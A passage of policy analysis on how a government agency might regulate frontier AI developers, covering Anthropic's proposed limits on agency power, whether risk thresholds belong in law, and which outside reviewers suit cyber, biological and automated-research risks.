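Anthropic also describes ways to stop the agency from overreaching. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, and might have to go to court to impose a penalty or block a release. One such violation would be a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The evaluator's judgement could then determine whether the agency may act, so how evaluators are chosen matters more than the size of the fines.

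Setting thresholds by law would stop companies from rewording them when a model gets close. It would also make mistakes harder to correct. A legislature could hardly have kept up with Anthropic's revisions of its automated AI research threshold. It could work for the law to set how much harm is unacceptable and who has to prove what when the evidence is unclear, and for an expert agency to update the detailed definitions and tests.

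The best outside reviewer depends on the danger. In cyber, a government institute with its own simulated networks can already check a company's conclusion without seeing its secrets. For biological weapons, governments are better placed than private auditors to review a decision on CB-2, because they know more about likely attackers and can handle expert assessments that are too dangerous to publish. Assessing automated research requires outside reviewers to work inside the company for weeks at a time. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access that the company had chosen to give and could withdraw.
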